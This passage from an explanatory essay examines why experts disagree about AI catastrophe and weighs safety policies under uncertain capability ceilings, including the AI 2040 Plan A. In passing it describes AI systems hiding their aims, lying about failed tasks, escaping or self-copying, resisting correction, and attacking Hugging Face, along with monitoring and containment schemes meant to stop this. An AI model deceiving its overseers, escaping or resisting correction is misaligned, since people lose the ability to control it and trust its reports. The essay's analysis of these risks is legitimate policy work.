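Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects and many of its capabilities, which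 take up much of the public debate, weren't strong cruxes.

The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Estimates moved only a little, and partly because of outside events. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

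Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. Rosenberg and colleagues point to wider views about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group looked at the fate of large mammals on most continents after people arrived and concluded that a more intelligent species is often fatal to a less intelligent one. The concerned group was also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were of little use for forecasting.

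*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that ideally rational people who know each other's estimates can't disagree, but notes that the theorem's weak point is its assumption that everyone starts from identical prior beliefs. People who start from the expectation that change is slow don't share priors with people who start from the extinction of the mammoths. It also isn't unusual for adversarial collaborations to end without anyone changing their mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them, and about 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

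According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had badly underestimated near-term AI progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI went on to achieve. This is some evidence against assuming that AI will change slowly, but it needn't have much effect on a sceptic's estimate of extinction risk, because progress on capabilities wasn't the evidence sceptics were waiting for.

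### Disagreements about facts

A much larger comparison also found that the two sides disagree mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme, and then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk.

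The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are a good example. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do today. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that are at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them, and that will block it the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence forever would be like writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century. LeCun's argument could hold even if the ceiling on intelligence is very high, provided the defenders' AI kept up.

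The method is limited because the speakers are all guests on one podcast, and about three quarters of their conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise that the language models had to infer. But the finding fits the factual disputes about the ceiling fairly well. One dispute is about how close people already are to the ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people with good tools are near it in forecasting and persuasion, while the AI Futures Project sees no reason for the ceiling to be there. Another is about how ability turns into power. Luuk expects slow experiments and withheld permissions to hold back even a brilliant system, while the AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to get past many of these obstacles through persuasion.

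New evidence could settle much of this disagreement. Researchers can rerun forecasting contests and persuasion experiments with each new model, and can measure how much AI speeds up research. An AI system that clearly beats the best human teams at a task would refute a low ceiling for that task, but a failure to beat them might only mean that nobody has built a good enough system yet.

Some disputes that seem to be about facts are about words, and some people who seem to agree are only using the same words. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to increase gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees, but adds that the face of Mount Everest is gradual too, and you still wouldn't want to ski down it. Forecasters face a similar problem because they need questions with clear answers. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question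 on which forecasters gave "human-machine intelligence parity" a 95% chance by 2040. The question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so we would learn little from the answer about who ends up with power.

### Who has to prove what

People who agree on what is known and what is uncertain can still disagree about what to do in the meantime. The think tank CNAS (2025) accepts that nobody knows whether AGI is possible or whether people could control it, but argues that policymakers must take precautions against the worst outcomes "before it is too late". On this view, the burden of proof falls on those who say AI is safe, because a society that waits for proof of danger may get it only when it can no longer act.

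Narayanan and Kapoor think whoever proposes drastic measures should have to justify them. They argue that restrictions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They would rather governments prioritize reducing the uncertainty. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* complains that the promise of imminent AGI already skews debates about what AI is doing to society now.

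The AI Futures Project objects to treating "speculative risk" as a separate category that deserves low priority, and to the idea that people shouldn't prepare for dangers that aren't yet immediate. The objection has some merit, since the claim that AI will remain a normal technology is also a forecast about systems nobody has built. But a government can't prepare for every disaster anyone can describe, and it needs some way to rank those without precedent.

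Probabilities are the usual way to rank them, and critics doubt that a figure with so little behind it should guide policy. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains the problem with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. If someone asks for the probability of rolling a star, you might reasonably say 1/3, but you have evidence for only one star in six sides and against only two. Lohn therefore splits an expert's view into evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. The stated probability is then

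$$p=\frac{C}{C+N}$$

and ignorance drops out of it altogether.

Lohn applies this to the institute's two groups, which began at 0.1% and 25%. The sceptics could have had C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, and the concerned group C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998. Both groups would have had the same tiny amount of evidence for a catastrophe, and the 250-fold gap would have come entirely from how much evidence each thought it had against one. Lohn doubts the groups really believed this, because the concerned group treated past extinctions as evidence for its view. But a single probability from each group isn't enough to rule it out, so Lohn wants policymakers to also ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side.

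Giving up on single probabilities wouldn't necessarily help the sceptics. It is very hard to rule out a catastrophe that experts know almost nothing about, and Lohn acknowledges that this could push governments towards more aggressive policies. A government that ignores a risk because nobody can quantify it is in effect assuming that the risk is small. Lohn also concedes that estimates of evidence and ignorance still try to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

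New evidence about AI can't show who ought to bear the burden of proof. It could help with the narrower question of whether to trust arguments with many steps, if somebody kept a record of how often predictions from such arguments came true. The sceptics in the 2023 project said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. But people can disagree about what a demonstration shows, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face.

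### Lost benefits against a catastrophe

Suppose that a ten-year halt would remove all danger from AI but delay cures that could save 10 million lives a year, so that 100 million lives are lost. Suppose too that the totals of 40% and 0.4% are chances that AI kills all eight billion people alive. The pessimist expects the halt to save about 3.2 billion lives and supports it. The optimist expects it to save about 32 million, fewer than the delay would lose, and opposes it. But extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later. If the optimist counts those lives too, the halt may look worthwhile even with the same forecast.

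Other values support different strategies. Some people think letting patients die for certain is worse than running a small risk of something terrible. Others think no company has the right to impose even a 0.4% risk on people who never agreed to it. As Koçak and colleagues note, more information is unlikely to resolve disagreements about values, and the parties may have to bargain instead. Evidence can still make the choice less painful. If Aguirre is right that less capable AI could provide most of the benefits, far fewer people would die because of a halt at that level.

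People who disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe can also support the same policy. One of the institute's sceptics saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both were "too damn high".

### RAND's diagnosis

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) at RAND try to explain what the polarised debates about strategy leave out. They argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI, each dependent on the other: people must be able to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and rival powers need a security arrangement stable enough to give them the chance to build such a world.

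Yuan (2026), who introduced a Chinese version of the paper for Fudan University, describes a debate between people who insist on rapid progress and people who see AI as a threat to human existence. Yuan says this debate hides the more important question of how humanity can keep its ability to choose its own direction, and adds that even the United States and China, as rivals, both want to avoid losing that ability.

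If the two needs do depend on each other, that helps explain why neither camp gives way. Those who fear a rival can argue that a halt without a security arrangement encourages cheating, and those who fear AI can reply that a country gains nothing by winning a race to build AI it can't control. Both objections are sound, so each camp can keep refuting the other's plan without improving its own.

RAND's shared goal is broad enough for nearly everyone to accept, which limits how many disagreements it can settle. The pessimist and the optimist could both promise to keep humanity in charge of its future, then disagree about whether the next training run endangers it. Agreement on particular measures is harder to reach. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article in Asterisk, looks for measures that Narayanan and Kapoor can support along with the forecasters who predicted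 rapid AI progress in *AI 2027*.

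## Which safety conclusions hold whether the ceiling is low or high

A safety measure is more likely to last if it makes sense to people who disagree about how capable AI can become. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) looked for such measures in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The colleagues included three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who, unlike Kapoor and Narayanan, expect AI to transform the world radically within about ten years.

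The article grew out of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Participants spent two days looking for a strong disagreement about the next few years and were surprised to find none. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between the two views. In the joint article, published two months later, both groups kept their long-term forecasts and listed what they would support anyway, without trying to find a middle ground.

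### What both groups recommend

Both groups say that nobody has solved alignment, and that on the current path AI systems will stay misaligned in ways that tests often miss. They advise treating every system as possibly misaligned and never giving one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. Current AI should therefore have no autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions.

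They want laws that require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures. Developers should also publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe to use, and independent auditors should examine those systems during training and at the end of it. Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and outside researchers need legal safe harbours that protect them when they test a company's models. Governments need their own technical experts to evaluate models and organise defences that AI companies can't provide.

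Both groups also think the spread of AI products through the economy is generally good. People get the benefits, learn where AI fails, and can use it to defend against attacks. But AI companies plan to automate their own research, and both groups want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Both also think news of capabilities, safety incidents and control methods should reach the public quickly.

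These recommendations rest on some agreement about the future. Both groups call AI a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. They agree that the world would stop being normal if this happened within a decade. Strong AGI doesn't have to think better than the best people, so Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect granting that AI could upend the world even if the ceiling is low. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon AI could match people at everything, as well as how far it could surpass them. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it would need long experience of the real world.

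Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast already looks doubtful because OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof in 2026, though that was mathematics, and people had posed the problem long before.

### What they left unresolved

Kapoor and Narayanan think alignment is helpful, but they also expect other ways of controlling AI to help manage its effects. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agree about weaker systems, but expect those other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider alignment extremely important for strong AGI.

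They also disagree about what automated AI research would lead to. *AI 2027* predicts rapid gains in capability, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks outside the laboratory, such as a lack of real-world data, to limit progress. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if AI improves itself recursively, their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong. They therefore have a reason to want news of self-improvement, even though they don't expect it to produce superintelligence.

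Benchmark scores won't settle the matter soon, because both groups thought AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they disagree about how much that would show about AI's usefulness at work. In the *Common Ground* article, they said they were jointly developing measurements that could show which future is coming. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a different way to test AI in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. Its 18 authors include Narayanan but nobody from the *AI 2027* group.

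### Eleven conclusions under each ceiling

The first six conclusions in this table come from the joint article. The other five are common in arguments about AI safety.

| Conclusion | Under a low ceiling | Under a high ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| AI should not control critical systems on its own | Yes, mainly because it makes mistakes | Yes, mainly because it may hide its aims |
| Developers should disclose safety measures and incidents | Yes | Yes, for the same reason |
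| Independent auditors should check developers' claims | Yes | Yes, for the same reason, but more often |
| Governments should have experts who can track AI | Yes | Yes, for the same reason |
| No company should automate AI research in secret | Yes, because outsiders can't oversee it | Yes, and outsiders may also have no time to react |
| Useful AI should spread through the economy | Yes | Yes, at least until strong AGI |
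| Containment will be enough indefinitely | Yes, if companies use it properly | No |
| Developers must solve alignment before AI reaches some level of intelligence | No, though alignment would help | Yes |
| Whoever gets there first wins everything | No | Only if the lead lasts and the winner keeps control |
| Releasing powerful models openly is safe | Depends on the model and on society's defences | No, above some level of capability |
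| Governments must ban superintelligence | No | Only if alignment won't come in time |

### One reason or two

The case for disclosure holds whether the ceiling is low or high, because outsiders can't respond to a danger they haven't heard about, whether it is a medical chatbot that gives bad advice or a system that has tried to escape. People who disagree about the ceiling can still judge a proposed disclosure rule in the same way, by asking whether it would tell outsiders what they need to know.

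They may disagree about how strict the rule should be. Suppose AI companies report on their research every three months. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year, or roughly a third more efficient between reports. If ten years of progress took only one year, algorithms would become about 16 times as efficient between reports, and each report would be badly out of date before the next one arrived. People who consider this likely will want weekly reports or inspectors inside the company. Others will find that excessive but won't want to abolish reporting.

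Two separate reasons support the rule against giving AI autonomous control of critical systems. The first is that AI is unreliable. Both groups said they wouldn't be surprised if AI still couldn't be trusted to book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, and that a system might fail to book the flight and then lie about it. The second is that a capable system could behave well until it had enough power to stop people from correcting it.

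These reasons call for different evidence. Suppose an AI system manages an electricity grid, a person has to approve everything it does, and the approvals cost $10 million a year. If the system's mistakes would otherwise cost $20 million a year, both sides want the approvals. If the system then becomes ten times as reliable, mistakes would cost only $2 million a year, and anyone worried only about mistakes will want to drop the approvals. Someone who sees a 1% chance each year of deliberate sabotage costing $5 billion will still want them, because the expected loss is $50 million a year. The two sides now disagree about the approvals, although neither has changed its view of the ceiling.

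A measure that the two sides support for unrelated reasons is therefore more fragile, because one side's reason can disappear altogether. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI, but only after someone has rigorously shown that the AI is aligned or adequately controlled. Years without a blackout wouldn't show this, since a deceptive system could have the same record.

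The effects of spreading useful AI may also depend on the ceiling. If the ceiling is low, each new use brings benefits and experience, and people can withdraw a system that works badly. If it is high, the same is true of today's AI, but companies and governments that come to depend on it may find it harder to refuse the next, more dangerous system.

### Containment and the deadline for alignment

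The AI Futures Project had earlier rejected the claim that control without alignment is enough. In the joint article, the two groups disagree much less. Both want control measures for today's systems and neither wants to rely on alignment alone, but they still disagree about whether control will always be enough. Control will be enough if the ceiling is low for escape and deception in particular and companies use the methods that work.

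Whether developers must solve alignment before some threshold depends on whether control eventually fails. If it does, alignment has a deadline, though nobody knows when it is. Otherwise, alignment is one useful safety improvement among many.

Karnofsky's argument about large AI populations complicates this, because it implies there might be a threshold even under a low ceiling. The threshold would depend on how many copies were running and what they had access to, so testing each copy's intelligence wouldn't reveal it. The joint article's advice never to give a possibly misaligned system enough power to cause a catastrophe covers this case, as long as "system" includes all the copies together.

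### Winning the race

According to *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026), Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". Neither a low nor a high ceiling is enough to make this true. A high ceiling gives the leader more room to extend its lead, but the leader still has to control its own AI and disable its rivals before they can defend themselves.

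If the ceiling is low, being first may matter less than using AI well. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor follow the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in treating a technology's spread through the economy as central to its effect. On that view, a country that uses second-best AI in every factory could gain more than the country that invented the best AI. An AI-enabled coup within a country would still be a danger even with a low ceiling.

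### Open release

The two groups agree that AI should spread, but this doesn't settle whether developers should release their models openly. A company can sell an AI product worldwide while keeping the model on its own servers.

If the ceiling is low, the case for open release is that it gives defenders better tools and stops a few companies from holding all the power. But even then, not every release is safe, because expert-level help with a known pathogen could be dangerous if society is poorly prepared.

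A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded and improved. This is a reason to test a model thoroughly before releasing it openly, whether the ceiling is low or high. If the ceiling is high, the developer also has to consider what other people might turn the model into, so people who expect a high ceiling will still want to forbid some releases that others would allow after testing.

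### A ban on something that may be impossible

In 2025, more than 800 people, including computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, backed a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably, according to Republic World's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). If the ceiling is low, such a ban might seem to have no downside, since it forbids something nobody can build.

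To enforce it, regulators would need to limit something they can measure before training, such as computing power. Under a low ceiling, a limit as strict as the one Scher and colleagues propose would block a great deal of ordinary, useful AI to prevent a system that could never be built. The limit might still reduce misuse, but governments could do that with less restrictive rules.

A high ceiling doesn't automatically justify a permanent ban either. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a plan in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, instead of letting companies create it in 2030. Semafor describes the plan as a temporary pause in frontier research. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers" and that getting the benefits requires avoiding the risks.

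Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the means as slower research, more transparency from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries. Kapoor and Narayanan have already endorsed more transparency and want to keep power from concentrating in a few companies. They would find slower research much harder to accept, because its main benefit is extra time to prepare for a superintelligence they don't expect.

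### From recommendation to law

Some of the agreed measures have since become law. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 and apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits check whether a company follows its own published standards, so a company that promises little has an easier audit. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties of this kind. A sponsor's November outline would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's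 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

In September, six leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that they promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. They later agreed to hire the auditor by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who counts as independent, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different levels of rigour. The objection is sound, though her firm sells such assessments.

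Governments have done less to build their own expertise. An executive order in June 2026 set up federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but Newsday reports that developers can choose whether to take part.

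## Choosing a safety strategy when the height of the ceiling is unknown

The Asilomar AI Principles, which AI researchers and others drew up in 2017, include a Capability Caution Principle. It says that, since there is no consensus, people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".

Taken literally, the principle is neutral, because it is a strong assumption either that AI will stop near human level or that it will never stop. Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, nevertheless reads it as advice to plan for a high ceiling, because assuming no upper limits is safer until concrete evidence shows otherwise. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told her that AI safety researchers should assume the worst case by default, as cryptographers do, because "if we are wrong we will still be in great shape."

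That is true only if the preparations require little sacrifice. A cryptographer who overestimates attackers picks a longer key than necessary and wastes a little computing time, but a government that overestimates AI and halts its development may delay cures for years. People can also endorse the principle and still prepare for different futures. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it but worried that it would distract people from job losses and from terrorists who use AI. Guruduth Banavar of IBM liked it because he didn't want artificial limits on how advanced AI could be.

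### Three strategies and four rules

Suppose a government has three options. It can join a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose. It can let AI advance in stages, stopping at each stage until developers have shown that it is safe to continue. Or it can rely on resilience alone. The losses in this table are made up, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Strategy | Loss if the ceiling is low | Loss if the ceiling is high |
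|---|---|---|
| Halt | 40 | 20 |
| Staged advance | 15 | 45 |
| Resilience only | 0 | 100 |

The halt loses less under a high ceiling because some of the systems it blocks would have done great harm.

A government that wants to avoid the worst loss compares the larger number in each row (40, 45 and 100) and picks the halt. It doesn't need to know how likely a high ceiling is, but it would pick the halt even if that chance were one in a million. A small change in the losses can also change the choice. If the staged advance lost 39 under a high ceiling instead of 45, the same rule would pick the staged advance.

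Another rule is to minimize the greatest regret, where regret is how much more a strategy loses than the best strategy would have lost in the same world. The halt's greatest regret is 40, under a low ceiling. The staged advance's is 25 and resilience's is 80, both under a high ceiling, so this rule selects the staged advance. The rule's weakness is that its result can depend on options nobody takes. If a total ban that loses 60 under a low ceiling and nothing under a high one is added to the options, the staged advance's greatest regret rises to 45 while the halt's stays at 40. The rule then selects the halt, although the ban itself is not chosen because its greatest regret is 60.

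The third rule uses probabilities. If p is the chance of a high ceiling, the expected losses are

$$\text{halt: }40-20p\qquad\text{staged: }15+30p\qquad\text{resilience: }100p$$

Resilience has the smallest expected loss if p is below about 21%, the halt if p is above 50%, and the staged advance in between. These thresholds depend heavily on the made-up numbers. For example, a high ceiling also means that a halt delays greater benefits, so perhaps the halt's loss should be 40 in both worlds. The staged advance would then remain best until p reaches 83%.

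The fourth rule is to keep options open until more is known. Suppose p is 30%. The government's best choice now is the staged advance, with an expected loss of 24 units. If it could learn the height of the ceiling first, it would choose resilience or the halt accordingly, and its expected loss would be 6. The information would therefore reduce the expected loss by 18 units, which is more than the loss from a staged advance that turns out to be unnecessary.

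LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, argues for this kind of "optionality". It sees a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and deep uncertainty about what such AI will be able to do, and it assumes that governments will inevitably have to oversee it to some degree. It therefore argues that governments should build the capacity to do so before they know exactly what they will need it for. *Radical Optionality*, an essay that makes the same argument, warns that uncertainty makes delay tempting but that delay has its own risks.

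Some governments already plan without relying on a single forecast. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, combines six major uncertainties into five futures. The Centre for Future Generations also has five scenarios, including one in which capabilities level off and one in which AI improves itself rapidly. Officials can use such scenarios to see which policies would fail badly in at least one of them, without first agreeing on how likely each one is.

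The example considers only two ceilings, but there are more possibilities, and ceilings differ from task to task. The zero for resilience under a low ceiling is generous, since Karnofsky's large population of human-level systems could be dangerous and a coup doesn't need superintelligence. It also assumes that governments build the resilience. The 20 for a halt assumes that the halt lasts. A single number for each outcome also hides who loses what. It isn't obvious how to put a patient who dies waiting for a cure and a company that misses a year's profits on the same scale.

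### The harm drastic measures do if AI is normal

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the third rule. A sound probability comes either from similar past events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker, and they think AI risk has neither. The losses are just as uncertain, since nobody can be sure whether some policies raise or lower the chance of a catastrophe. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

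Narayanan and Kapoor think that keeping powerful AI in a few hands fails this test. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also object on principle to a state limiting people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor develop this in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees with them that AI is affecting jobs slowly, but thinks its unpredictable new abilities justify "extraordinary" government action. Narayanan and Kapoor say an intervention is more extraordinary the more it has of three features: acting on harms that are only anticipated, restricting people who aren't directly responsible for the harm,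 and bypassing the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

Their main practical objection is that such measures escalate. Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons have been enormously expensive but somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI and think rivals can match the best systems within months. A government trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would therefore have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually where researchers may travel. The next powerful digital technology would prompt calls for the same restrictions, so the government's powers might never lapse.

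Narayanan and Kapoor cite a precedent from the United States, which once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Programs that find security holes automatically have been far better at it than people for years, and anyone can download them, yet defenders became their main users. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such transitions hurt at the time. For example, 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites before defences improved.

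Narayanan and Kapoor accept some restrictions. They think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they consider export controls on chips a modest measure. But if restrictions provide only a few months, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use that time on defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies find their own security holes.

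This argument is persuasive about misuse, the essay's subject, but less so about a superintelligence with aims of its own. A hospital with well-patched software is safer from hackers of roughly human ability, but we can't infer that it would be safe from a far more capable system. The claim that AI has no physical bottleneck is also in tension with proposals to track chips, although it will become more accurate as training gets cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience needs many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, which the US federal government does badly. They worry that this is why drastic action by a president looks attractive.

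### Whether the two errors are equally bad

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that underestimating AI is much worse than overestimating it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten writes that an unnecessary slowdown would mostly mean a few more years of problems that society has already learned to live with, while failing to slow down when necessary could lead to extinction.

The table already reflects some of this inequality, since a needless halt has a regret of 40 and misplaced trust in resilience has a regret of 80. If the loss of 100 were 1,000 and nothing else changed, the chance of a high ceiling at which a government should stop relying on resilience alone would fall from 21% to about 1.5%. Someone who includes everyone who might ever live in the loss could push that threshold as close to zero as they like. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a reason to distrust the method, because calculations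 with infinite losses tend to give absurd results.

Another reader objected that the reply assumes the slowdown does no terrible damage, and asked people to imagine immigration police with a bigger budget and orders to hunt for illegal data centres. A third said that if people had halted AI development a decade ago, there would be no AlphaFold, which biologists use to predict the shapes of proteins. Someone answered that AlphaFold is a narrow system, which people worried about superintelligence don't need to stop, but the first reader doubted that a real halt would have exempted it.

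I. J. Good's successors and their critics agree that extinction is irreversible. Whether people can reverse a needless halt depends on its design. A restriction that expires unless a legislature renews it is a much smaller mistake than a permanent agency with secret powers, even if both block the same training run.

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a detailed example of a staged strategy. Its six authors, including Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, describe a world in which the US government makes only good decisions while other countries pursue their own interests as usual. They present the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

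In the story, the United States and China declare their computing infrastructure and temporarily stop training new models. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, reports an estimate in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. Each country moves the chips it finds to data centres that the other's auditors can inspect. Training then resumes under a capability limit, which both countries raise together, at the same rate. Companies must publish their algorithms, but not their trained models.

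In the story, the two countries stop making their AI systems more capable in the mid-2030s, when the systems are about as good as the best human experts. Huge numbers of them then work on alignment inside data centres with connections so slow that a system would need decades to copy itself out. Other companies' AI systems monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. The authors don't think these barriers would hold a superintelligence, so nobody builds one until alignment is solved. This happens in 2040, but the pause can last longer.

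Each side also puts its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, so China's are in Canada and America's are in Mongolia. If the agreement collapses, each side is supposed to destroy its own computers before the other can take them. Otherwise both would resume the race with far more computing power than they had when they stopped.

Alexander explains why *AI 2040* doesn't propose simply halting AI development. Treaties break down, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might secretly build a superintelligence in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a university's computers could eventually train a dangerous system. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* says that even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so.

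The equipment for checking compliance would be cheap. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in an interview with Kokotajlo, give its initial cost as less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. The social burden is much larger. Even the "slowdown" would bring faster change than any people have lived through. By 2036 or 2037 in the story, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and everyone lives on a dividend from the AI economy.

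The plan would also be dangerous. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt it, and he and his co-authors think there is only a 5 to 20% chance that governments will adopt it or something like it. In the comments on Mowshowitz (2026), *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone speaking for the plan's modellers estimated a 50% chance that the agreement would collapse or badly weaken by 2040. Both estimates can be right only if at most 30% of those failures end in total catastrophe. That seems optimistic, since Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. Presumably he expects the years of alignment research to leave the world better prepared.

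Another commenter doubted that anyone could keep control of a million digital John von Neumanns for years, however good the monitoring. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the politics are the harder problem. China would want access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions the United States is least likely to make. China would see an agreement that preserved the American lead as containment.

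### Whether Plan A suits only one world

Mowshowitz takes Plan A seriously without endorsing it, and says that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon "should absolutely not want to implement Plan A". Alexander writes that if AI is on track for only a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything "and none of this really matters". Several of his readers replied that it would matter, because the plan would delay those inventions for no reason. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* is very favourable to the plan but faults its limited treatment of slower progress.

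This objection confuses slow progress with a low ceiling. If AI soon equalled the best experts and could never do better, the pause in the mid-2030s would sacrifice nothing, because no better AI would be possible. Most of the other problems the plan addresses would still arise, including mass unemployment and huge numbers of AI workers to keep under control. The plan is a poor fit if AI stays well below the best experts for decades, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

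Even there, the damage depends on the kind of restriction. One of Alexander's readers, a sceptic about superintelligence, asked whether the plan would cap capability or slow all growth. He said he could accept a cap, since he doesn't expect AI to reach it. But chip inspections and the duty to publish research would apply from the start. A company that can't keep its discoveries to itself has less reason to pay for research, which would be a loss if AI were only another useful technology.

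Plan A is partly a strategy of waiting for warning signs, because the government in its scenario acts only after several frightening advances convince it that events are out of control. If progress is slow, that government might never act.

### Waiting for a sign

The same sceptic said he would change his mind and support some international agreements if AI pushed economic growth above 10% a year, put more than 20% of workers out of a job, or caused security threats far worse than any so far. An AI system that escaped in the wild and secretly copied itself to other machines would also change his mind.

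Committing to such a list in advance is useful, but the economic signs would probably come late. If companies take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, growth and unemployment will lag far behind what AI can do. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first instead of saving them for last. His median estimate is that AI will completely take over AI research by the end of 2028, when most other workers could still have jobs.

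Signs of escape are hard to agree on. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month, the attack met at most part of the sceptic's condition, and people drew opposite lessons from it. Kokotajlo also warns that there may be no sign if a misaligned system hides its aims.

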